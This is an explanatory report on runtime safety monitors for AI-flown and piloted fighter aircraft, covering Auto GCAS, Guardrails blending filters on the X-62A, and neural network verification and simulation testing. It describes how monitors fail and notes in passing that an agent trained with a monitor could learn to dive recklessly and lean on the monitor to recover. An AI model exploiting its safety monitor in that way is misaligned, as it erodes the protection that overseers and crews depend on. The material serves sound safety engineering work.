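| 1 | Do no harm | Do not activate if a supporting system has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow. Let the pilot interrupt a recovery. |
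| 2 | Do not impede the pilot (also written "do not interfere") | Do not activate during landings. Let the pilot choose the level of protection or turn the system off. |
| 3 | Avoid collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer. |

This order suits a collision-avoidance system because, nearly all the time, a competent pilot is flying the aircraft and is not about to hit anything. An automatic 5 g pull at the wrong moment could injure the pilot or cause a collision with a tanker. If Auto GCAS cannot verify its data, it therefore does nothing and leaves the pilot in control.

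That default would be a poor choice for a monitor over an unproven agent, because if the monitor loses its data and does nothing, the agent keeps flying with no protection. It would usually be safer to disengage the agent and give control to the safety pilot. Engineers can copy the recovery manoeuvre from Auto GCAS, but they need to reconsider what happens when the monitor fails.

### Unnecessary recoveries

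An activation when there is no danger is called a nuisance activation or, if no collision was imminent at all, a false fly-up. During development, one pilot suggested that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Pilots' trust in automatic recovery, which a later section covers more fully, also determined a number in the design.

Researchers set that number with the help of a 1995 study. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated its timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured each recovery by the time still available, with zero meaning the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS activates with less time left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation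 does not count as a nuisance.

In the 30-degree dive described above, an immediate 5 g pull-out that begins at 213 metres would just scrape the ground. One that begins 1.5 seconds earlier, at about 401 metres, clears it by 188 metres. Auto GCAS has to act between those two heights. Above 401 metres it would annoy the pilot, and below 213 metres it would be too late. (The 1.5 seconds here is a margin that the designers chose, although it has the same effect on height as the delay in the earlier calculation.)

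Measurement errors also have to fit inside this narrow window. An altitude error of 270 feet, or 82 metres, would use up nearly half of it. A ridge that is higher than the terrain map shows reduces the margin in the same way. Designers can add a safety buffer, but every extra metre makes nuisance activations more likely. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose between a normal setting and a less protective one with smaller buffers for low-level flying.

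A monitor can have larger buffers for an AI agent than for a human pilot, who might get annoyed and switch the monitor off. But if larger buffers make the monitor stop the agent every time it flies low, the test team learns little about how the agent flies at low altitude, and an aircraft in combat may lose an advantage it needs.

### How many aircraft and pilots it has saved

The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system. This is the latest official count. An earlier AFRL statement gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither the latest AFRL count nor Lockheed Martin's is dated, so Lockheed Martin's may include a more recent save.

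Counting an event as a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious. It was also easy for the first save, in which the aircraft came out of a strafing attack just over 500 feet above the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In other cases, the pilot might have pulled up a moment later without the system.

The number of accidents is stronger evidence. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS had gone more than eight years without an accident of this kind. The 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 amount to about 2.6 a year. The two periods are not directly comparable because the fleet and its flying hours have changed, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall to zero. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of such accidents is harder to assess because AFRL's short description does not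 explain the calculation.

Auto GCAS transitioned to the F-35 in 2019, according to AFRL, but many F-16s still do not have it. Taiwan planned to begin installing it in July 2026 and to finish by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Lawmakers there had pressed for it since January, when an F-16V disappeared off the coast with its pilot. Auto GCAS might not have saved him, because the air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash, and the system is designed not to activate when equipment it depends on has failed. Lockheed Martin was also due to supply the system for Israel's F-16s in December 2026, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

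This record shows that an automatic monitor can take control of a fighter at the last moment, in regular service, without pilots rejecting it. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because human pilots rarely need the recovery, whereas a badly trained agent might need it many times in one flight and from attitudes no pilot would choose. Unless its developers penalise each activation, an agent that trains with the monitor switched on could also learn to dive at full speed and rely on the monitor to pull up. The aircraft would then use the monitor in every attack and lose its extra layer of protection.

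### Enhanced safety rules in HAVE HOLIDAYS

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran a test programme named HAVE HOLIDAYS on the X-62A, alongside the HAVE HEAT intercepts. According to Kohler, it included "testing of enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles from violating operational limits set by the user. That wording suggests that operators can choose limits for a particular flight, such as the edges of a test area, in addition to the aircraft's permanent safety trips.

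The programme also put a third-party agent (one not made by a prime contractor) on the aircraft and added more computer chips for processing sensor data. Kohler's account for the Air Force lists the agent and the safety rules next to each other, but does not say that the team tested the rules on the agent. DefenseScoop, citing the Air Force, reports that the experiment integrated the agent "to evaluate updated safety constraints". The Air Force's own wording does not support such a specific claim, because the team could have tested the rules with another agent or with prepared commands.

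An unfamiliar agent might approach a limit in ways that the rule writers had not expected. Prepared commands, which would also suit the VENOM simulator tests, can reach every limit but cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A convincing test would use both and report how often the rules intervened, how close the aircraft came to each limit, and how many interventions were unnecessary.

The Air Force has published no results of this kind. It describes the programme mainly as a way to reduce the technical risk of integrating new software and hardware, and says the team completed all ground testing for both programmes within three months. It has not said whether the enhanced rules disengage an agent, as the safety trips do, or change its commands while the agent keeps flying.

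## Filters that blend in a safe manoeuvre before a limit is reached

Changing an agent's commands while it keeps flying avoids several problems with switching it off. Near an altitude floor, a switch could make the command jump from 0.2 g to 5 g in one control cycle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that repeated jumps can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment. They compare such abrupt switching to a car that can intervene only by braking as hard as it can. A latched design switches less often, but it ends whatever the agent was doing.

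A fighter may need to fly along a limit for minutes at a time, for example just above a minimum altitude or beside a border, so ending the task is a serious drawback. Singletary and colleagues argue that conservative safety trips may be too restrictive for this kind of flying. Their filter, Guardrails, mixes the command from the pilot or agent with a safe one and gives the safe command more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit.

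### Invariant sets and control barrier functions

A set of states is invariant under a controller if an aircraft that starts in the set and follows that controller never leaves it. The set is control invariant if at least one controller can keep the aircraft in it. The set of all states above an altitude floor is not control invariant, because it includes dives that no controller can stop in time. The smaller set of states from which the aircraft can still recover is control invariant.

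*Control of Flight* (2026) traces the mathematics to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Roughly, a set is invariant if the motion at every point on its boundary is inwards or along the boundary. This condition applies only at the boundary, so an aircraft may approach a limit at any speed from which it can still turn away at the last moment.

A control barrier function makes the restriction gradual. If h is the margin to the limit, the controller has to satisfy

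rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Suppose α(h) is 0.1h per second. With 1,000 feet of margin, the aircraft may lose up to 100 feet per second, and with 100 feet of margin it may lose only 10. The margin can keep shrinking but never reaches zero.

The usual filter of this type solves an optimisation problem many times a second to find the permitted command closest to the pilot's, as in the simulations in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. This works only if a permitted command exists in every state in the set. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is difficult to verify for a vehicle with limited controls. Altitude alone does not meet the requirement. An aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor and descending at 400 feet per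 second already breaks the condition above, and no command can correct this immediately because a pull on the stick takes time to slow the descent.

### A margin measured along the recovery

Guardrails uses a simulated recovery instead, as some Simplex monitors do. Its designers supply a backup controller, k_b, and a small set of states in which they know that the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. In every cycle, the computer simulates the next T seconds as if the backup had just taken over. It finds the smallest value of h along the simulated path. It also calculates a second function, h_b, which is at least zero if the path ends in the small safe set. The implicit safety function, h_I, is the smaller of these two values:

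h_I = min(smallest h during the recovery, h_b at its end)

The function is "implicit" because it has no explicit formula, so the computer has to run the simulation to find its value. A Simplex monitor needs to check only whether the recovery would succeed, while h_I also measures how much margin would remain. For example, the 5 g pull-out from a 30-degree dive in the previous section lost about 213 metres of altitude. If that aircraft is 500 metres above the floor, h is 500 but h_I is only about 287, assuming that the pull-out starts at once and h_b is larger than 287.

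The states where h_I is at least zero form a control invariant set, because the backup can keep the aircraft in it. Engineers only have to prove in advance that the small set is safe. The simulation then extends this set, which alone would leave the aircraft very little room to manoeuvre.

### Blending the two commands

The filter sends the aircraft the command

k = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b

where k_d is the command that the pilot or agent desires and λ is the backup's share, between 0 and 1. In Guardrails,

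λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I))

where β is a positive number that the designers choose. Far from the limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. At the limit, λ is 1.

Suppose β is 0.5 and h_I is 1, so λ is about 0.61. The pilot pushes the stick forward, requesting 0.2 g, while the backup commands 2 g. The filter sends 0.39 × 0.2 + 0.61 × 2, or about 1.3 g. Level flight takes about 1 g, so the aircraft's path curves gently upwards even though the pilot is pushing the stick forward.

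| h_I | Backup's share, β = 0.5 | Command sent | Backup's share, β = 2 | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 0.44 g | under 0.1% | 0.20 g |
| 2 | 37% | 0.86 g | 2% | 0.23 g |
| 1 | 61% | 1.29 g | 14% | 0.44 g |
| 0.5 | 78% | 1.60 g | 37% | 0.86 g |
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 g | 100% | 2.00 g |

The right β depends on the units of h_I. If h_I were in feet, a β of 0.5 would keep the backup's share below 1 percent until the margin was about 9 feet, which is far too late. For geofences, Singletary and colleagues converted the distance to the fence into a time to collision.

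Units also matter when one filter enforces several limits by using the smallest margin. Designers have to put margins such as 500 feet of spare altitude and 12 seconds to a fence on a common scale before comparing them. A poor scale would not invalidate the proof, which depends only on whether h_I is negative, but it could make the filter intervene much too early for one limit and very late for another.

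### Why the aircraft cannot cross the boundary

The value of h_I changes continuously, so it cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. At zero, λ is 1, so the pilot's command has no effect and the backup alone flies the aircraft. By the definition of h_I, the backup's path from that state does not break the limit. As the aircraft follows that path, the rest of the path does not break the limit either, so h_I does not become negative.

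Singletary, Swann and colleagues gave this argument for an earlier version of the filter in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022). They used the filter to keep a remotely piloted drone inside an invisible box at more than 100 kilometres per hour, running all the calculations on a 10-gram microcontroller.

The pilot's command has no influence at the boundary, so the guarantee holds even if a pilot tries to break the limit or an agent behaves erratically. The proof requires the aircraft to start inside the set and the commands to change smoothly enough with its state. The blend also stays within the limits of the controls, since any mixture of two commands between 0.2 and 4 g is also in that range.

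But a mixture of two safe manoeuvres can be worse than either. Suppose an aircraft is flying straight at a fence, the pilot rolls left to avoid it, and the backup commands an equal roll to the right. With λ at 0.5 the two commands cancel, and the aircraft keeps flying towards the fence until λ has grown enough for the backup's command to outweigh the pilot's. The limit still holds, but the filter has delayed a turn the pilot was already making correctly.

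### Turning away from a geofence

The backup for the X-62A was a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction was shorter. In a steady level turn with bank angle φ, the wings must produce extra lift to support the weight. The load factor and the turn radius are

N = 1 / cos φ

R = V² / (g tan φ)

At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the load factor is 2 g and the turn radius is about 2.35 kilometres. An aircraft heading straight for the fence moves forward by one radius before it is flying parallel to it. The turn must therefore begin about 2.35 kilometres, or 12 seconds, from the fence, plus the distance covered while rolling into the bank.

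If the aircraft approaches the fence at an angle of 30 degrees, the same turn uses only about 315 metres. An aircraft flying parallel to the fence needs no room. Because h_I accounts for the aircraft's heading, a pilot can fly close beside the fence, which a fixed 2.35-kilometre buffer zone would prevent.

The choice of turn direction is a weak point in the theory, because the theorem requires the backup's command to vary smoothly with the aircraft's state. When the aircraft is flying almost straight at the fence, a slight change of heading can switch the shorter turn from left to right. Designers could avoid this by fixing the direction early. Singletary and colleagues may have done this, but they do not give the backup's exact implementation.

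### The X-62A flights of September 2024

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, a team working with the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School flew 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. Singletary and colleagues know of no earlier use of a control strategy based on barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The pilot's stick inputs went to Guardrails, which sent load-factor and roll-rate commands to the X-62A's control system. The developers had tuned the backup in simulation and with pilots' feedback on how it felt.

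| Limit | Setting | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed in range, but the measured value overshot by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Both limits held, with mild oscillation |
| Geofence | A straight boundary | Flew directly at it, then tried to roll into it | The limit held |
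| All three kinds together | A geofence, an altitude floor and a load-factor range | Pushed against them repeatedly, for 10 minutes in one test | The geofence and floor held, but load factor again overshot slightly |

In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some influence. When the pilot flew away from the ceiling, λ quickly fell to zero. The pilot had much less control in the geofence test. For about 25 seconds the pilot made aggressive roll commands towards the fence, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft kept flying parallel to the fence.

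Another test combined the geofence with the altitude floor. The pilot flew toward the fence with the nose about five degrees down, so the aircraft would approach both limits at about the same time. The filter rolled the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g, which turned it away from the fence and stopped the descent. The pilot then took over and ended the run.

Adding the load-factor limit made the limits more likely to conflict. In one of these tests the aircraft banked to 75 degrees, where a level turn requires about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. Even at 4 g, the upward part of the lift is only about 1.04 times the weight at that bank, so the aircraft has almost no lift to spare for stopping a descent. To pull up harder it would have to reduce its bank, but then it would turn more slowly and come closer to the fence. It stayed within both limits during the test,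 but might not have been able to from a slightly worse position.

### Whether all 14 tests succeeded

Singletary and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate. Their plots support this for the altitude and geofence limits, which held even when pilots deliberately pushed against them. A later section covers how much statistical evidence 14 successes provide.

For load factor, the claim is true only if a small overshoot still counts as success. Strictly, any measured value above 4 g is a violation. An overshoot of this size was harmless because an F-16 can fly at much more than 4 g. But if engineers had set the limit at the most the airframe or pilot could withstand, an overshoot of even a fraction of a g might matter.

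The load-factor result also provides little evidence about blending, because the filter enforced that limit more simply, by keeping the commanded load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, as fixed limiters do on other aircraft. In the developers' model, the actual load factor approaches the commanded one smoothly, without overshooting, so limiting the command should also limit the load factor. The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way and briefly overshoots.

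Singletary and colleagues reply that they chose the cap because it greatly simplified the design. They suggest removing the overshoot either by setting the cap some distance inside the limit or by treating the load factor as a state to protect and using a more detailed model of how it responds. The first option is easy, but the pilot would lose some of the permitted range. For example, if the measured load factor never exceeds the command by more than 0.3 g, a cap of 3.7 g would keep it within 4 g.

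### Oscillation and pilot authority

Near the altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down for part of a 50-second period when the pilot kept pushing against the filter. As the aircraft approached the limit, λ rose and the backup pushed the aircraft away. Then λ fell, and the pilot's command brought the aircraft back.

The earlier example shows why this is hard to avoid. If the pilot keeps requesting 0.2 g and the backup keeps commanding 2 g, the mixture is 1 g, enough for roughly level flight, when λ is about 0.44. This happens at an h_I of about 1.6 with β at 0.5, and at about 0.4 with β at 2. A higher β therefore lets the pilot get much closer to the limit, but it also makes the filter respond more sharply. Around the balance point, a small loss of margin changes the command four times as much with β at 2 as with β at 0.5. Since the aircraft responds to commands with a delay,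 a sharper correction is more likely to overshoot and start an oscillation.

Singletary and colleagues acknowledge the oscillation and say they could have reduced it with a blending function that took more control from the pilot near the limit, or with a more aggressive backup. They chose not to because they gave high priority to leaving the pilot adequate authority there. This is a reasonable choice for a human pilot, who may have a good reason to be near the limit and may have information that the filter lacks. Mild bobbing is a minor drawback at 18,700 feet, but it could be more serious close to the ground or next to another aircraft.

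They also found that the filter became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and suggested optimising the backup or retuning the blend to give the pilot more room. Retuning the blend cannot solve both problems, because β is the only parameter to adjust and setting it to give more room also makes the corrections sharper.

Van Wijk and colleagues found much stronger oscillation in a simulation of an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second. Its normal controller steered towards a point far beyond a geofence, while the backup steered away from the fence. The aircraft stayed inside the fence, but the blend switched between almost no backup and full backup, so the aircraft rolled one way and then the other.

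Their remedy was to calculate the smallest backup share that satisfies the barrier condition along the whole simulated recovery, instead of setting the share with a fixed exponential formula. The oscillation disappeared in their simulations. The method needs more calculation than Guardrails but less than a full optimisation, which can choose any permitted command:

| Filter | Equations to simulate for an aircraft model with 8 variables | How it chooses the command |
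|---|---|---|
| Guardrails-type blend | 8 | A fixed formula sets the backup's share |
| Optimal blend | 24 | The smallest backup share that meets the barrier condition |
| Full optimisation | 72 | The permitted command closest to the pilot's |

The optimal blend has a direct formula, so the flight computer does not have to solve a large optimisation problem in every cycle. Van Wijk and colleagues note that certification requirements may rule out solvers for such problems.

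However, both blends apply the same share to the roll and load-factor commands. If a pilot flying towards a fence needs to pull up, the filter weakens the pull because of the fence, even though pulling up may be harmless. Separate shares would fix this but would require a solver again.

A blend can oscillate less than a full optimisation. In the drone research, Singletary and colleagues tuned both filters to approach the limit quickly on a simulated pendulum, and only the optimisation oscillated. They attributed this to numerical instability in the solver. The optimisation still allowed quick movement along the limit, where a blend weakens the pilot's commands. Which filter flies more smoothly therefore seems to depend on the tuning and the vehicle. So far, only the simple blend has flown on an aircraft like the X-62A.

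### A guarantee about the model

The proof applies to the developers' mathematical model of the aircraft, which is much simpler than the X-62A. The model treats the aircraft as a point and assumes that the nose is aligned exactly with the flight path. It also leaves out wind and does not predict how the airspeed changes.

In the 60-degree turn described above, a steady wind of 20 metres per second towards the fence would carry the aircraft about 380 metres further than the model predicts. Designers can add a buffer for this, but the guarantee then depends on the wind speed they assumed.

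Omitting airspeed is more of a problem because hard manoeuvres reduce it, and Singletary and colleagues report rapid speed losses in some of the tests. An aircraft that slows from 200 to 150 metres per second loses about 44 percent of the maximum lift its wings can produce, so a recovery that was possible at the start of a turn may be impossible halfway through. Singletary and colleagues suggest future work on limiting pitch angle and angle of attack, which might prevent such losses.

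They defend the simple model by pointing out that engineers commonly design flight controls with simplified models, and by citing theory and experiments in which barrier functions kept drones and legged robots safe with even cruder ones. The flights are better evidence, because the altitude and geofence limits held on the real aircraft despite everything the model left out. But in the load-factor overshoot, the aircraft exceeded a limit that the model predicted it would stay within, so a simplified model can be good enough for one limit and too simple for another.

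The proof also assumes that the filter receives the aircraft's exact position, speed and attitude. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by surrounding the simulated recovery with an envelope of possible errors and requiring the whole envelope to stay within the limit. This works only if engineers can state a maximum error for the sensors. The error from a wrongly set altimeter could exceed that maximum, and the filter would then enforce a floor at the wrong height.

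They deliberately left errors in the aircraft model out of this proof, while their related work on model errors assumes a perfectly known state. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method to models with uncertain parameters, such as those that determine how strongly a vehicle responds to thrust. An aircraft in service has both sensor and model errors, so engineers would need a margin that covers both, and a larger margin makes the filter intervene earlier.

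### From human pilots to AI agents

Singletary and colleagues write in their introduction that Guardrails supervises both human pilots and AI-based flight controllers, but in the September 2024 flights it supervised only human pilots.

The proof also holds for an agent whose commands meet the same mathematical conditions, because the backup alone flies the aircraft at the boundary. The evidence about how the aircraft behaves before it reaches the boundary is less applicable to an agent. A pilot who feels the aircraft resisting can ease off, but an agent trained without the filter has never seen its commands produce only part of their usual effect, and it may respond by commanding more. An agent can also reverse its commands many times a second, which could make the oscillation worse. Training the agent with the filter on would get it used to the reduced effect, but it might then learn to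 rely on the filter, as it could with an automatic recovery system.

An agent may also put the aircraft in positions that these pilots did not test. The backup turn assumes the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank. An agent in a dogfight could approach a floor while inverted, which would require a different backup manoeuvre.

On the other hand, designers have less reason to preserve an agent's authority near a limit. They could let the backup take almost complete control earlier, which should reduce the oscillation that Singletary and colleagues accepted for the pilot's sake. This would sacrifice some of the performance near the limit that made blending attractive.

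## Evidence that limits hold, from analysis, simulation and flight

Before engineers rely on a filter, monitor or agent to keep an aircraft within its limits, they need evidence that it does. Mathematical analysis can cover every input in a range, but only for a model simple enough to analyse. A simulator can run millions of cases, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the aircraft. Flight tests use the real aircraft but cover far fewer cases.

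### Bounds on a network's outputs

Suppose a tiny neural network turns one input, x, into a load-factor command. The input lies between 0 and 1, and the network calculates

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

command = 1 + 4a − 4b

Engineers want to prove that the command never exceeds 4 g. A test at x = 0.3 gives 2.2 g, but it provides no guarantee for any other value of x.

They can instead work out the range of each quantity. Since x is between 0 and 1, a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 0 and 0.5. The command is largest if a is 1 and b is 0, which gives 5 g. This calculation neither proves the limit nor shows a violation, because a and b depend on the same x and can't take those two values together. Dividing the range of x into pieces makes the bounds tighter:

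| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Bounds on the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 to 3 g |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 2 to 4 g |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 to 4 g |

The command stays at or below 4 g in every piece, so the limit holds for every possible x, including untested values.

In an exact method, engineers consider two cases for each max(0, …) unit: it outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once they fix the case for every unit, the network becomes a linear formula. In this example, the command is 1 + 4x when x is at most 0.5 and 3 when x is larger, so the true maximum is 3 g. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 units.

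The program Reluplex uses this approach and avoids checking many of the combinations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, but that the computation it requires grows exponentially with network size. Air combat agents can be much larger than the networks such tools handle easily. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that switches between several networks, each with 12,288 units in its hidden layer.

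A limiter placed after the network would also keep the command below 4 g, with much less effort. Proofs are more useful for requirements that a fixed limiter can't enforce because they link an output to the situation, such as "when the aircraft is within 1,000 feet of the floor and descending, the command is at least 2 g".

### Proofs about the whole loop

Even a proof of that requirement would not show that the aircraft stays above the floor. Altitude depends on hundreds of commands in a row, and each command changes the state that the network receives next. Engineers therefore have to analyse the network and the aircraft together, as a closed loop. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which applies this to a network version of ACAS Xu, defines the goal as proving that the system can't reach any unsafe state within a chosen period. A typical analysis goes like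 this:

1. Start with the set of states the aircraft might be in.
2. Find bounds on the commands the network could give in those states.
3. Calculate every state the aircraft could reach one time step later under those commands.
4. Check the new set for unsafe states, and repeat from there until the period ends.

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) keeps the second and third steps separate, so engineers can use any existing network-verification tool for the second.

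The calculated bounds are slightly too wide at every step, and the excess accumulates. If the calculated range of altitudes grows by 5 percent per step, a range of 10 feet becomes about 1,300 feet after 100 steps, or ten seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second. The range may then extend to the ground even when the aircraft could not hit it. Engineers can reduce the excess by dividing the starting states into smaller cells, but this requires many more calculations.

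Sensor images make the problem harder because they contain too many pixels to divide into cells. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) avoids this by adding a second network that produces images from a few variables, such as the aircraft's position. Engineers check the two networks as one, with those variables as the input. The proof covers only images that the second network can produce, so it might leave out a dirty lens or an unusual cloud.

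Results for a neural network alone can differ from results for the closed loop it controls. Reluplex proved properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but a 2022 paper cited in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) is titled "Closed-loop ACAS Xu NNCS is unsafe" (NNCS stands for neural network control system). Christensen and colleagues, however, cite proofs that simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X avoid collisions in closed loop. They also cite a comparison of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool is both complete (able to settle every question) and able to handle large problems.

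Verifying an F-16's behaviour is a much larger problem than verifying a collision-advice system. A public F-16 model by Heidlauf and colleagues, intended as a benchmark for verification tools, builds up to an automatic ground-collision recovery. It uses 13 equations for the aircraft's motion and engine (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*). Dividing 13 variables into only ten intervals each would produce 10¹³ cells, and a computer checking a million cells per second would need about four months. A dogfight adds a second aircraft, which raises the number of cells to 10²⁶ and the time to about three trillion years. Practical tools don't check every cell separately, but these figures show why a proof for one recovery manoeuvre is much more realistic than a proof for a dogfighting agent.

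The AI agents in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which trains agents to dogfight, flew the X-62A without formal proof that they would comply with safety rules. In a 2024 update, the Department of Defense said the team had developed ways to train and test that compliance "in advance of formal verification methods" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024).

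### Safety nets

With a safety net, engineers don't have to prove that a network is always right. They find the inputs for which it is wrong and store them with the correct answers in a separate list. At each decision, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for VCAS, the VerticalCAS system from the earlier domain coverage example, and for HCAS, a similar system that advises pilots to turn. Both are open source and based on early ACAS X prototypes. The correct advice already exists as a table, but such tables are too large for current avionics. Even a heavily reduced ACAS Xu table exceeds 2 gigabytes, whereas a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A network can store most of that information in much less space.

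In the best designs, the network gave the correct advice for at least 97 percent of the table's entries, and the list supplied the rest. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the full table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. It matched the table at every grid point because Christensen and colleagues checked each one and added every error to the list. This method suits learned software well because engineers can run the same check and make a new list after retraining the network.

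The guarantee covers only the grid points, though, and an aircraft's real position and speed will nearly always fall between them. An earlier safety net covered the continuous regions between the points by using verification tools on 304,000 boxes of inputs, but only for one speed per aircraft and one value of the time until closest approach. The newer work covers every time value in the table but still holds each aircraft's speed constant in HCAS.

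Both studies also depend on a table of correct answers. If the table contains bad advice, the safety net will repeat it. No such table exists for a dogfight, and if one did, developers would have little reason to train an agent by reinforcement learning. A safety net could suit a monitor better. Engineers could calculate in advance whether a backup manoeuvre would succeed from each point on a grid, and use a safety net to store the answers compactly.

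### Varied simulations and searches for failures

Developers usually turn to simulation when a problem is too large for proof, but a simulator can leave out real conditions such as sensor noise. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, which preceded the X-62A flights, agents received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, Pope and colleagues report. The agents did learn a kind of altitude limit, because an aircraft that descended below 1,000 feet lost the fight. Pope and colleagues' own agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 and finished second in the contest.

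But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The programme added them before real flights. An agent's victories in a simulator without such rules are weak evidence of how well a version that must follow them would perform, because some of the agent's best turns may have overloaded the aircraft.

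HAVE REMY, a 2025 project of the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, trained missile-evading agents for the X-62A and tried to prepare them for errors in the simulator. Engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The aircraft might be heavier in one run and respond to commands after a delay in the next. An agent that scores well across all of these conditions can't rely on one exact model. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the team hoped the real aircraft would fall within the range of variations used in training.

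Varying the simulation prepares the agent only for differences that the developers thought to include and varied widely enough. If the simulated response delay ranges from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds and the real delay is 0.25 seconds, the variation has not prepared the agent for it. Very wide ranges can make the agent fly too cautiously, because it learns to handle simulated aircraft that behave unlike any real one.

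Developers often report large numbers of simulated flights. Lockheed Martin used "billions of simulated missions" to shape HAVE REMY's agents, according to a release that The Aviationist quotes. Most of these flights are training runs, during which the agent keeps changing, so they don't test the final agent. To test it, engineers should freeze it and run it in scenarios it did not train on.

Random scenarios are also an inefficient way to find rare failures. If an agent breaks the altitude floor in one of every million random starts, 100,000 random runs have about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. A failure search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. Engineers give each run a score, such as its smallest margin above the floor, and a search program changes the starting speed, the wind or the opponent's manoeuvres to make that score smaller. If one run leaves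 800 feet of margin and a slightly faster start leaves 500, the program tries an even faster start. It stops when the margin becomes negative, which gives engineers a specific failure to study.

A search can get stuck at a small positive margin while a failure exists elsewhere, so finding no failure does not prove that the limit always holds. The results also do not measure how often failures will happen, because the search is designed to pick unusual cases.

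Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes a related method. The company, which supplied agents for the X-62A, trains its agents in a league where the best ones face increasingly capable opponents over millions of simulated dogfights a day. Such opponents will expose tactical weaknesses, but they are trained to win. A search for limit violations would instead reward them for pushing the agent through a limit such as an altitude floor.

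### From simulator to aircraft

Air combat agents have not flown exactly as they did in simulation. After the first X-62A flights, the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Shield AI also found that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". In early flights, test pilots thought its agent approached the other aircraft too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to remaining distance, which engineers added to the agent's training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately but gives no figures.

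The HAVE REMY team flew its agents in simulators of increasing realism and watched the planned manoeuvres from a simulator cockpit before flying them. Most of the real flights went as expected. Wang recalled that in one, the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, instead of banking left and pulling. This outside turn produced negative g, and the crew floated out of their seats. The manoeuvre may have been a valid way to escape the missile, and the F-16 can withstand some negative g. A requirement that set only a maximum load factor would have allowed it, but the 0.2 g minimum in the Guardrails tests would have ruled it out.

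How well an agent transfers from simulation to flight also depends on what it controls. Before HAVE REMY, Lockheed Martin flew agents in an L-29 jet trainer against a virtual opponent, with eight test cases per flight, and reported "clean sim-to-real transfer". Those agents gave only heading, speed and altitude commands, and something else had to fly the turns. This arrangement can hide many errors in a simulator's model of the aircraft. The ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, according to Search, so such errors were more likely to affect them.

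Search explains, however, that the ACE agents received the opponent's position from the opposing aircraft, in fewer than 100 numbers, instead of working it out from sensors. A simulator can imitate such data almost perfectly, so the ACE flights are better evidence about whether flying skills transfer from simulation to flight than about how an agent would cope with a target that its radar has lost.

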